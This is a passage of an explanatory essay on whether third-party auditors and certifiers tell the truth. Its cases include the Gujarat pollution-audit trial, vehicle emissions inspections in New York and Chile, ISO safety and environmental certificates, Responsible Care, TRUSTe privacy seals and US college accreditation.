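Egan-Jones, whose arrival had apparently made S&P more careful, is one of the agencies most active in private ratings. Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* reports that it issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, or roughly one rating per analyst every two working days. Its founder, Sean Egan, attributes the pace to investment in technology, including AI, and says critics are hostile to technology. The investment firms Blue Owl, Carlyle and Apollo have stated in fund documents that they don't accept its ratings. Jarvis's *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings* reported in autumn 2026 that the SEC had declined to recognise Egan-Jones for rating bonds or asset-backed securities, and that the firm had hired a former SEC official to oversee its ratings.

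## What happened when auditors were assigned, paid from a pool and checked

The Indian state of Gujarat has tried assigning pollution auditors to factories, something the United States never tried with rating agencies and issuers. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial they ran with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Some factories continued to choose and pay their auditors, while others had to accept an auditor picked at random. Independent teams then measured the pollution again to check whether the auditors had reported it truthfully.

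### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Every year, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a report by an outside auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

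The scheme's rules already included some of the remedies that economists recommend. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and one that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. But doing the work properly at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and factories that kept the old arrangement paid 24,000 on average. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

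Nobody seems to have believed the figures. The regulator assumed they were unreliable and gave most reports only a formal review. Industry sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them, but lost.

### The trial

The sample was 473 factories, mostly textile works, in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one.

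Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same outlets. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

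The colleges also back-checked factories that still chose their own auditors, to find out how truthfully auditors reported under the old arrangement. They did this only near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors it might happen or giving the regulator the results. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the factories, including ones that had never filed a report.

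### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met it, and 73% of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the back-checks didn't. Both would have bunched if factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most of them could already meet. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. An auditor bribed to hide pollution would have no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier, but one who hadn't taken a sample might well write down a figure slightly under the limit for every factory.

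The next table covers all the pollutants. The first three rows follow from the researchers' estimates. The last row is calculated with Bayes' rule, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, the true shares would be lower.

| | Factory chooses and pays | Assigned, pooled and back-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
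| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Share of "compliant" reports that were true, at most | 66% | 92% |

Under the old arrangement, an auditor's report that a factory complied with a limit should have raised a reader's estimate of the chance that it did from 56% to 66% at most. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and an auditor's report of compliance was fairly good evidence.

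Lying may not explain all of the difference between audits and back-checks. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day, whereas back-checkers came without warning. But factories under the new arrangement also knew when the auditor was coming, and their audits differed from the back-checks by only five points. Unless factories prepared far more carefully for auditors they had hired themselves, the auditors must have caused most of the 29-point difference.

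The reform changed how the same firms reported, rather than attracting more honest ones. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both arrangements at once. On average, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory it had been assigned to than at one under the old arrangement. A stricter comparison, using only readings matched to back-checks, found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

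Some auditors under the old arrangement were better than others. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that audit firms with a reputation for accuracy charged more. Defenders of certification would expect this, but the premium was clearly too small to keep auditors honest across the market.

### Did the factories pollute less?

The better audits in Gujarat apparently also reduced pollution. In the final survey, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new arrangement. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* and mentions both air and water. In the trial, most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated effect on air pollution was small, and the true effect could easily be zero.

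A few extremely dirty factories under the old arrangement account for part of the result. Capping their readings at the 99th percentile lowers the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because these factories had a history of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which cut their pollution but stayed above the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure notices or orders to cut off the factory's power. When they found pollution below one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of its actions were that severe. A factory slightly over the limit therefore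 had little reason to cut its pollution, even if its auditor reported honestly.

The records improved and pollution fell, which is evidence against the view that audits are mostly ritual. But the auditors were measuring the same pollution that the court wanted to reduce, and the sceptics' argument is weakest in such cases. Factories could also avoid an honest audit by not filing a report, and around 30% of the sample filed none in a given year. The researchers suspect that especially dirty factories were among them under the old arrangement.

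Honest audits cost more, and cleaning up also costs money. Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of about $7,300, but warn that these numbers are far from definitive.

### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers in the Gujarat trial introduced random assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together, because 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The results therefore don't prove that auditors should be paid from a pool, since the back-checks might have caused most of the effect.

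Pollution readings reported under the new arrangement had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. That looks like an effect of the bonus, but the timing is the only evidence for it, and factories under the old arrangement had no back-checks in the first year to compare with. Back-checks alone may also have improved accuracy. Towards the end of the trial, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at factories under the old arrangement, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

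Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have helped. If auditors had reported badly only because they were short of money, the extra income should have improved their work everywhere, but the same audit firms kept reporting differently under the two arrangements. Duflo and colleagues also think the parts of the reform depend on one another. A better-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the money and skip the sampling. If auditors are checked but factories still choose them, a reputation for leniency still helps them get work.

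### What lasted

The regulator adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which funded the study, reports that the board approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. Its list of changes includes random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but not the bonus for accuracy. J-PAL reports that since March 2015 software has matched auditors to factories so that neither auditors nor officials can choose.

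How the auditors are paid is less clear. A grant report on Grantome, a database of research funding, says that the state introduced central payment, while J-PAL says that factories pay a fixed cost. Both could be right if factories pay into a pool. Random assignment continued for some years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reports an official notice that the board would again allot auditors by lottery that spring.

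It is harder to say whether the reports stayed truthful. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), looked at 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in the state, the CAG found that auditors' chimney readings did not match those from the regulator's inspections and from continuous monitors. The mismatch could reflect false reporting, or just measurements taken on different days. The reports covered large sites such as refineries and power stations, not the small and medium-sized factories in the trial, and the CAG did not take new samples. It also criticised the regulator for not pursuing auditors over missing data and for keeping the reports from the public.

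The regulator's capacity is also a concern, because factories in the trial seem to have responded to the threat of penalties. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, even though the number of sites it had to supervise had grown several-fold since 2008.

India has since extended environmental auditing to the whole country, with looser rules than Gujarat's. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that authorities can assign auditors but companies can also hire them. The rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit, but leave the payment of fees to later guidelines. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service candidates, says that assignment is random. This may be true of audits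 that authorities order, while companies can still hire auditors for their own purposes.

### When drivers choose the inspector

Vehicle inspection in New York State comes close to testing the fixed price in the Gujarat package without the other parts. The state sets the price of an emissions test, but drivers can choose any licensed station. Most stations also do repairs, which are worth far more to them than the test fee of $11 to $27. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back to that station the following year.

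In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 New York stations between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, after adjusting for the area and the car's model, age and mileage. That is about one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

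Some stations test only their owner's fleet, such as police cars or utility vans, and have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues found that pass rates at these stations did not rise when they had more neighbours. This is good evidence against the idea that stations close together pass more cars because they attract better-maintained ones or learn from each other how to fix them.

The other answer relies on a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the codes stored in the car's computer, but the computer then has to run its self-checks again, which takes some driving. The state allowed cars from 1996 to 2000 to take the test with two of these checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so cheating was easier with the older cars. An additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had practically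 no effect on the newer ones, which is hard to explain without cheating.

New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They couldn't offer a lower price to win customers, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year. But new stations with no competitors nearby were slightly stricter than average.

Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates because, unlike the Gujarat team, they had no second measurement of each car. In another study of vehicle tests, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found the same kind of bunching as in Gujarat, with the number of results dropping sharply at the legal threshold. When a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, though it is unlikely that so many had become cleaner that quickly.

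### Why the effect in New York was so small

An effect of less than a tenth of a point seems surprisingly weak if drivers want lenient stations and stations want customers. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) offers a plausible explanation, which is that most of the harm from competition has already occurred once drivers can choose between several stations, so one more competitor makes little difference.

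Barahona and colleagues studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area and about half of the local markets have only one. Using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, they followed the same cars and firms before and after a new competitor opened. After it opened, the chance that a car passed its whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected about half as many cars. The increase was largest where the new competitor ended a monopoly. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they too found almost no effect.

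Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened. Firms know about a new competitor roughly a year ahead, and may have been building a reputation for easy passes before drivers could go to it instead.

A higher pass rate could also mean that a monopolist had been failing good cars. But air pollution near the affected stations' markets rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived, which suggests that the extra cars passing were dirty. Some of that rise may have come from extra traffic, because the government mostly added competitors where the number of vehicles had grown. Another reason for caution is that a California study, cited by Barahona and colleagues, found that repairing cars after a failed test had no measurable effect on air quality. In Chile, Barahona and colleagues found no effect of competition on road accidents, even though safety checks had become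 more lenient. Drivers may learn about a worn brake from the inspection and fix it, or drive more carefully, even if the car passes.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm and making firms compete for the contract instead of for drivers. This agrees with the theoretical result that one rating agency often serves the market better than two. Where a monopoly isn't politically possible, they suggest assigning each driver to a station and charging a tax to switch, which resembles Gujarat's random assignment but lets people change stations if they move house. Inspection times did fall by 26% with competition, though this may reflect both quicker work and less thorough work.

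### Inspecting the inspectors

In 2010 New York State made nearly 7,000 checks on its stations, some undercover, and visited every station at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This is serious enforcement by most standards, but stations with more competitors still passed more cars.

Chile also enforces its rules intensively. Barahona and colleagues point out that this enforcement becomes less effective when most firms cheat in the same way, because a regulator that looks for unusual pass rates won't find any. Back-checks would still work if every auditor in the state were lying, because they compare an auditor's reading with a second reading from the same chimney rather than with other auditors' results.

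Under a 2002 law, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board licenses company auditors, investigates them and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues use it as the model for the AI inspector they propose. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published the Gujarat trial, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed what third-party auditors stood to gain.

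A regulator may achieve little by removing one lenient inspector. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research in which vehicle inspectors who changed jobs began to pass cars at their new station's usual rate. Inspectors earn hourly wages and gain little directly from a pass, so the leniency probably comes from the firm. The Gujarat auditors likewise adjusted to the arrangement they worked under. Changing what the employer is paid for seems more promising than replacing its staff.

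### Where a back-check is possible

Pollution is unusually easy to check. The college staff in Gujarat took readings at the same outlets with the same instruments and procedures, a median of about ten days after the auditor. Their results were also imperfect because emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch can't prove that an auditor lied.

Averaging many readings largely separates an auditor's bias from changes in conditions between a reading and its back-check. Suppose those changes typically make an honest reading differ from its back-check by one standard deviation. An auditor who shades every reading down by 0.3 standard deviations, about the average bias under the old arrangement, can't be distinguished from an honest one on any single reading. Over 100 independent pairs of readings, the typical error of the average shrinks to 1/√100 = 0.1 standard deviations, a third of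 the bias. The trial's bonus scheme used this method, averaging each auditor's errors across nine pollutants and many visits.

An auditor who judges how well a firm manages safety might visit once a year and reach one verdict. A second auditor can repeat the visit, but if the two disagree about whether managers listen to their staff, no measurement can settle who was right. Regulators could still back-check the parts that have a definite answer, such as whether a valve works or whether recorded training took place. But auditors might then become very accurate about those parts without taking more care over the rest.

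Random assignment is easier to use in other fields, since it doesn't require anyone to know the correct audit result. It costs more where auditors need a long time to understand a client, as in financial audits. For those, Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator might assign an auditor for several years at a time.

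## What ISO certificates say about quality, pollution and injuries

Auditors who certify firms to ISO's management standards judge whether a firm has a proper system for managing quality, pollution or safety, and whether its staff follow it. This is a less definite job than measuring chimney gases, as auditors did in Gujarat. To learn whether certified firms are cleaner or safer, researchers have had to compare lists of certified firms with separate records of injuries and emissions.

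### What the standards require

ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 covers the environment and ISO 45001 covers health and safety at work. Most of the research on injuries concerns OHSAS 18001, the older standard that ISO 45001 replaced. ISHN's *Waiting on ISO* explains that OHSAS 18001 contained "shall statements", which were requirements a firm had to meet. A certificate meant that an accredited outside auditor had found that the firm's system met all of them.

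All three standards require certain activities but leave most of the goals to the firm.

| | The firm must | The firm largely decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Find out what customers need, check its output and correct errors | What level of quality to aim for |
| ISO 14001 | Work out how it affects the environment, keep track of its legal duties and set targets | How much to cut pollution |
| ISO 45001 | Look for hazards, consult workers and investigate accidents | Which improvements to make first, and how fast |

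ISO 14001 sets no emission limits of its own. Two paint factories could both hold the certificate even if one released twice as much solvent as the other, as long as each knew its legal duties and was working towards its own targets. The omission is partly deliberate, because the same standard has to suit both a bakery and an oil refinery. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, is designed the same way.

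### How a certification audit runs

A firm that wants an ISO certificate hires a certification body, because ISO doesn't issue certificates itself. In the first stage of the audit, an auditor reads the firm's documents and decides whether it is ready for the second, in which auditors visit the site, interview staff, look through records and watch some of the work. The firm must fix serious failings before it gets the certificate, but a plan to fix minor ones is usually enough. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year and a full audit before renewal.

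Auditors see only a sample of what happens. Suppose supervisors skip the air test on 5% of a plant's tank permits, and an auditor picks 20 permits at random. There is a 36% chance that all 20 are in order. If the supervisors skip the test on 20% of permits, the chance falls to about 1%. An honest audit will therefore usually find widespread neglect of the firm's own rules, but will often miss occasional lapses. This assumes that the paperwork is truthful and that nobody tidied it before the visit, which the firm usually knows about well in advance.

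IAF's *Self certification is not a real thing* points out that certification auditors must follow a code of conduct requiring objectivity and freedom from personal interest. They also agree not to consult for the firm during the audit or for a set period afterwards. These rules should stop auditors from auditing their own advice, but the certification body still depends on a client that can switch to another certifier.

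IAF also claims that audits help employees understand how their work contributes to the firm's goals, especially when an auditor interviews them. If so, an audit could do some good even if the auditor found nothing wrong.

### Injuries at workplaces with a safety certificate

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined 1995–2016 certification records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual American workplaces. Workplaces with an OHSAS 18001 certificate tended to be safer, both because safer workplaces were more likely to get certified and because certification improved safety.

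Safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate in the first place. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that each additional case of injury or illness went with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard over the next two years, or 36% lower if the case was serious enough to keep someone off work. Bureau Veritas sells certification, so it has an interest in publicising the results.

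Certification also seems to have made workplaces safer. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that it reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. They matched certified workplaces with similar workplaces that therefore seemed about as likely to seek a certificate. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. The table illustrates this comparison with invented numbers of injuries per workplace.

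| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that got certified | 10 | 7.2 |
| Workplaces that did not | 12 | 11 |

Injuries fell from 10 to 7.2 at the certified workplaces and by one at the workplaces without a certificate. If the certified workplaces would have had the same fall anyway, they would have gone from 10 to 9, so certification reduced their injuries by 1.8/9 = 20%. Afterwards, they had 35% fewer injuries than the others, but this gap is larger because they had fewer to begin with.

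A buyer looking for a safe supplier can use the whole 35% difference. A government that made certification compulsory should expect no more than the 20%, and perhaps less, because firms forced to get certified might put in less effort than firms that volunteered.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. A plant that hires a more safety-minded manager may both apply for a certificate and have fewer injuries, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the manager's effect. The Bureau's figures also come from injury records that employers keep themselves. A plant that takes its new system seriously may record minor injuries it used to ignore, which would hide part of the improvement, while a plant worried about its certificate may record fewer. Even so, a 20% reduction is hard to reconcile with the view that audits are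 mostly ritual.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that, in a sample of 211 manufacturers listed in the United States, firms did better than expected on safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability after certification. The gains were larger at firms with complex and tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one part of the process quickly affects the next. Clear procedures probably matter more at such firms, whereas there is no obvious reason why a certificate held only for show would help them more than others.

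Results from Iran were less encouraging. Of three certified companies there, only one had a better safety record after certification than before, and a comparison with three other companies found no reduction in injuries either. But a sample this small could easily miss a 20% reduction in injuries. A plant that averages ten injuries a year will often have as few as seven or as many as thirteen by chance, so a fall from ten to eight would be hard to tell from chance. Across a hundred such plants, the same effect would cut injuries from 1,000 to 800, while chance would typically change the total by only about 30.

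### Injuries at firms with a quality certificate

ISO 9001 covers product quality, not worker safety, so injuries at firms that adopt it are a useful test of the sceptics' claim that audits draw effort away from whatever the auditor doesn't examine. If certified firms neglected safety to concentrate on quality records, their workers should have been injured more often.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. Sceptics would predict more injuries at the adopters, but injury rates there fell slightly, though the total cost of injuries didn't. The adopters might still have neglected something else that nobody measured.

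The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at adopters than at non-adopters. ISO 9001 may have made the adopters' products better, but the certificate could also increase sales without any change in the product, because many large customers buy only from certified suppliers. A company may also get certified as part of preparing to expand.

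American companies improved their financial performance relative to other companies after getting their first ISO 9000 certificate, but the size and timing of the improvement depended on which companies researchers compared them with.

### Mixed results on pollution

Governments have encouraged companies to adopt environmental management systems, including ones certified to ISO 14001. For example, Japan's environment ministry urged companies to use them to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and waste, according to *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020). The article describes researchers as divided on whether the systems help.

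*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) provides some of the most favourable evidence. It covers more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than those without one, and the difference remained after adjusting for other characteristics of the facilities. The "weak sword" refers to ISO 14001's weak arrangements for monitoring members and punishing those that shirk. Potoski and Prakash had expected voluntary programmes to attract shirkers, and wanted to know whether even weak enforcement could deter them.

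In a related study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analyzed about 3,700 facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. This is plausible because a firm has to find out what the law requires of it before it can meet the standard. The finding also makes the emissions result somewhat more credible, since a firm has less control over whether a regulator finds a violation than over its own pollution estimates.

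Other studies found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. An early version of *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four of them, published between 2005 and 2015. Nemati and colleagues suspected that averages were hiding differences between facilities. Some heavy polluters may get certified to reduce public pressure and attract fewer government inspections. If inspectors do visit less often, certification could have little effect on pollution at those facilities or even increase it.

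The published version, Nemati, Zheng and Hu's *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (2019), studies a sample of American makers of transport equipment. Its method allows the effect of certification to differ between light and heavy polluters. It also uses an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a facility more likely to get certified but has no other connection with how much it pollutes. Nemati and colleagues conclude that encouraging certification might be an effective policy for large firms.

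American facilities estimate and report their own toxic releases, which complicates any study that uses those figures. A new management system might teach staff to measure releases more carefully and find some they had missed, so reported pollution could rise even as the facility became cleaner. Back-checks could settle such questions in Gujarat, but researchers studying ISO 14001 have usually had to rely on the reported figures.

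### Cramming for the audit

Statistical studies can show that certification has little effect on average, but not why. Olivier Boiral, a management researcher in Quebec, looked for reasons in interviews with people at certified Canadian organisations. In 2007 he described much of what they did for ISO 14001 as ceremonial, because it showed outsiders that they conformed but wasn't part of everyday work. In 2012 he compared ISO certificates to academic degrees. Organisations often prepared for audits the way students cram for exams, updating records shortly before the auditor arrived, and some cared more about having the certificate than about learning anything.

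Sceptics would expect this last-minute preparation, and it fits badly with the idea that improvements last between audits. But interviews can't show how common it is or how much it matters. It may do some good, since a plant that inspects its fire extinguishers only before the annual audit still inspects them once a year.

In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared facilities certified to ISO 14001. Those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had done so superficially, although both groups held the same certificate.

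These differences affect how we should read an average. Suppose half of certified plants use their safety system every day and cut injuries by 40%, while the other half ignore it and see no reduction. The average reduction is 20%, the same as Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for OHSAS 18001. A retailer that required the certificate from hundreds of suppliers would get roughly the average benefit. But someone deciding whether to take a job at one certified plant would still not know whether that plant uses its system.

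### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association introduced a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1988 (Haight, Yorio and colleagues, *Safety Management Systems*, 2014). Four years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with their neighbours, but at first nobody independent checked whether they did.

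In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical firms. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Without audits or a serious threat of expulsion, a heavily polluting company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little to improve.

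Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that, in the years before certification became compulsory, members' plants polluted more than similar plants whose owners had not joined, but membership reduced accidents. One possible reason is that following the safety codes was in members' own interest anyway, since an explosion destroys a company's equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

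The association made outside certification a condition of membership in the 2000s. Comparing the industry before and after can't show the effect of auditing alone, because the association also introduced new management rules and public reporting at around the same time. Any of these changes could have led to an improvement. Companies that didn't want to pay for certification could also leave. If the dirtiest ones did, the average member would look cleaner even if no plant had reduced its pollution.

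ISO 14001, which has outside audits, had better results in Potoski and Prakash's work than Responsible Care had without them. This suggests that audits help, but the two programmes differ in many other ways, including the industries they cover.

### When the wrong firms apply

The privacy seals that Edelman studied had outside certifiers from the start, but the best known, TRUSTe's, still attracted worse applicants than average. As described earlier, popular websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Sites with complicated features might have had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or asked visitors to sign up for email, and those with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy.

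TRUSTe's list also got worse over time. About 1.8% of its certified sites were untrustworthy in January 2000, and 3.4% were in January 2006. These figures are lower than the 5.4% given earlier because they include less popular sites. The early figures are approximate because Edelman had to judge the older lists by how the sites behaved years later. His explanation for the increase is that reputable companies founded TRUSTe, partly to avoid government regulation, and more dubious sites then took advantage of the trust those companies had earned.

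Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two sites' seals in its first ten years. TRUSTe had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

BBBOnline examined its applicants more closely and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Neither seal restricted the software that sites offered or the amount of email they sent, so BBBOnline's better result probably came from admitting better sites rather than from what its standard required. But the evidence for that result is weak. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. About seven would be expected at the rate for other sites, but three or fewer would still occur by chance about 7% of the time.

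BBBOnline was stricter but did not come to dominate the market, and the laxer seal remained better known. BBBOnline had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. This outcome differs from what defenders of certification expect, which is that buyers will learn to prefer stricter certifiers.

### Why the results differ

OHSAS 18001 attracted safer workplaces, while TRUSTe attracted worse websites. The difference probably depends on how much good and bad applicants pay to be certified and how much each gains. In the earlier example, meeting the standard cost an unsafe firm four times as much as a safe one. A safety management system may also cost unsafe firms more, because a plant with many hazards has more to investigate and fix.

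A privacy seal was different because a dubious site could keep sending junk mail and still qualify. Suppose that the seal costs every site 50 in fees and paperwork. It is worth 30 to a famous shop that customers already trust, and 100 to an unknown site that wants their email addresses. Only the unknown site applies. In general, better firms have more reason to apply than worse ones only if

extra cost to the worse firm > extra gain to the worse firm

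A stricter standard or a more careful audit raises the left side. A large customer that insists on the certificate can make it more valuable to both good and bad firms, so more of both seek it.

Certification seems to have reduced injuries more reliably than pollution, and selection can't explain the difference. Employers bear some of the cost of injuries through insurance premiums, lost working time and staff turnover. If a new management system reveals that a machine keeps cutting people's hands, the employer gains something by fixing it. The employer has much less reason to act if the system reveals a legal but harmful emission, because others bear most of the harm. Responsible Care's better record on accidents than on pollution fits this explanation, as do the Gujarat factories, which cut pollution mainly where they faced severe penalties.

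Management certificates may work best where firms already have a reason to want the result but lack the information or organisation to achieve it. The existing studies can't confirm this, because they cover different industries and use different methods. A better test would be to take similar firms that had applied for certification, offer it free to a random selection of them, and measure injuries and pollution at all the applicants. A buyer who wants a cleaner supplier would be wise to ask for its emissions figures as well as its certificate.

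## What university accreditation, research assessment and rankings measure

ISO's management standards let a firm set most of its own goals, and university evaluators often give colleges similar freedom. Nobody can easily measure how much more a student learned at one college than she would have at another, so evaluators rely on things they can inspect or count, such as a college's finances, graduation rate, class sizes or professors' publications. A college can improve these figures by doing better work, by taking effort away from something nobody counts, or by misreporting them.

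### How American colleges get access to federal aid

In the United States, students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges that a federally recognised agency has accredited. *Higher Education* (2014), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put this aid at more than $136 billion in the 2013 fiscal year.

The college begins by writing an evaluation of itself. Volunteers, generally from other colleges that belong to the same agency, read it, visit the campus and write a confidential report. A board that includes people from member colleges and the public then decides on accreditation, and its decision can stand for up to ten years. Colleges pay the agencies' fees, so this is an auditee-pays arrangement, with the added complication that the examiners know their own colleges will be reviewed too. But people who run colleges probably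 know better than most outsiders where to look for problems.

Congress requires accrediting agencies to have standards for student achievement, but lets those standards vary with a college's mission. It forbids the Department of Education to specify what the standards contain. The department still has to decide whether they are effective in ensuring good education, which is hard to do without its own view of what students should achieve.

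### Which colleges the agencies punished

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether accrediting agencies sanctioned the colleges with poor results. Between October 2009 and March 2014, the agencies issued at least 984 sanctions to 621 colleges, about 8% of their members. They put 328 on probation and expelled 66, less than 1% of members.

GAO measured colleges' results using Department of Education figures on graduation, dropouts and loan repayment. Accrediting agencies don't have to use these figures, so the figures are fairly close to an independent measure. The table shows whether colleges with weaker figures were significantly more likely to lose their accreditation or go on probation. Most members of the regional agencies were public or nonprofit colleges, while 83% of the national agencies' members were for-profit.

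| Weaker colleges more likely to face sanctions? | Regional agencies | National agencies |
|---|---|---|
| All student outcomes combined | Yes | No |
| Graduation rate | Yes | No |
| Dropout rate | Yes | No |
| Loan default rate | Yes | No |
| Financial health score | Yes | Yes |

Taken together, the agencies were no more likely to impose these sanctions on colleges with weak student outcomes than on colleges with strong ones. This held for individual outcomes after adjusting for students' income, race, age and part-time study. Both kinds of agency did act against colleges in financial trouble.

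GAO notes that national agencies often set numerical targets for their members, while regional agencies typically let each college decide what counts as success. Although the national agencies' standards looked stricter, only the regional agencies' sanctions were linked to student outcomes. This may be because national agencies looked at other results, such as how many graduates found jobs. Those results could be more relevant to a vocational college than its graduation rate, but they are harder for an outsider to verify.

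Sanctions are an incomplete record of what an agency does. It can turn away a weak applicant, which then never appears among the members GAO studied, or help a struggling college improve without punishing it. The official graduation rate also leaves out part-time and returning students, who are common at community colleges. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there was no difference. The contrast with finances is still informative, because the same agencies did single out colleges with weak finances. Agency staff told GAO that academic quality was harder to oversee because it had few quantifiable indicators.

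Monitoring a college's finances protects students from a sudden closure. But a solvent college can teach badly for years, and its access to federal aid may help keep it solvent.

### The case of ACICS

According to iNFOnews' *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses federal recognition*, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), a national agency, once accredited more than 240 institutions with over 600,000 students, and those institutions received $4.76 billion in federal aid in 2015. Several prominent institutions had misled students about how many graduates found jobs.

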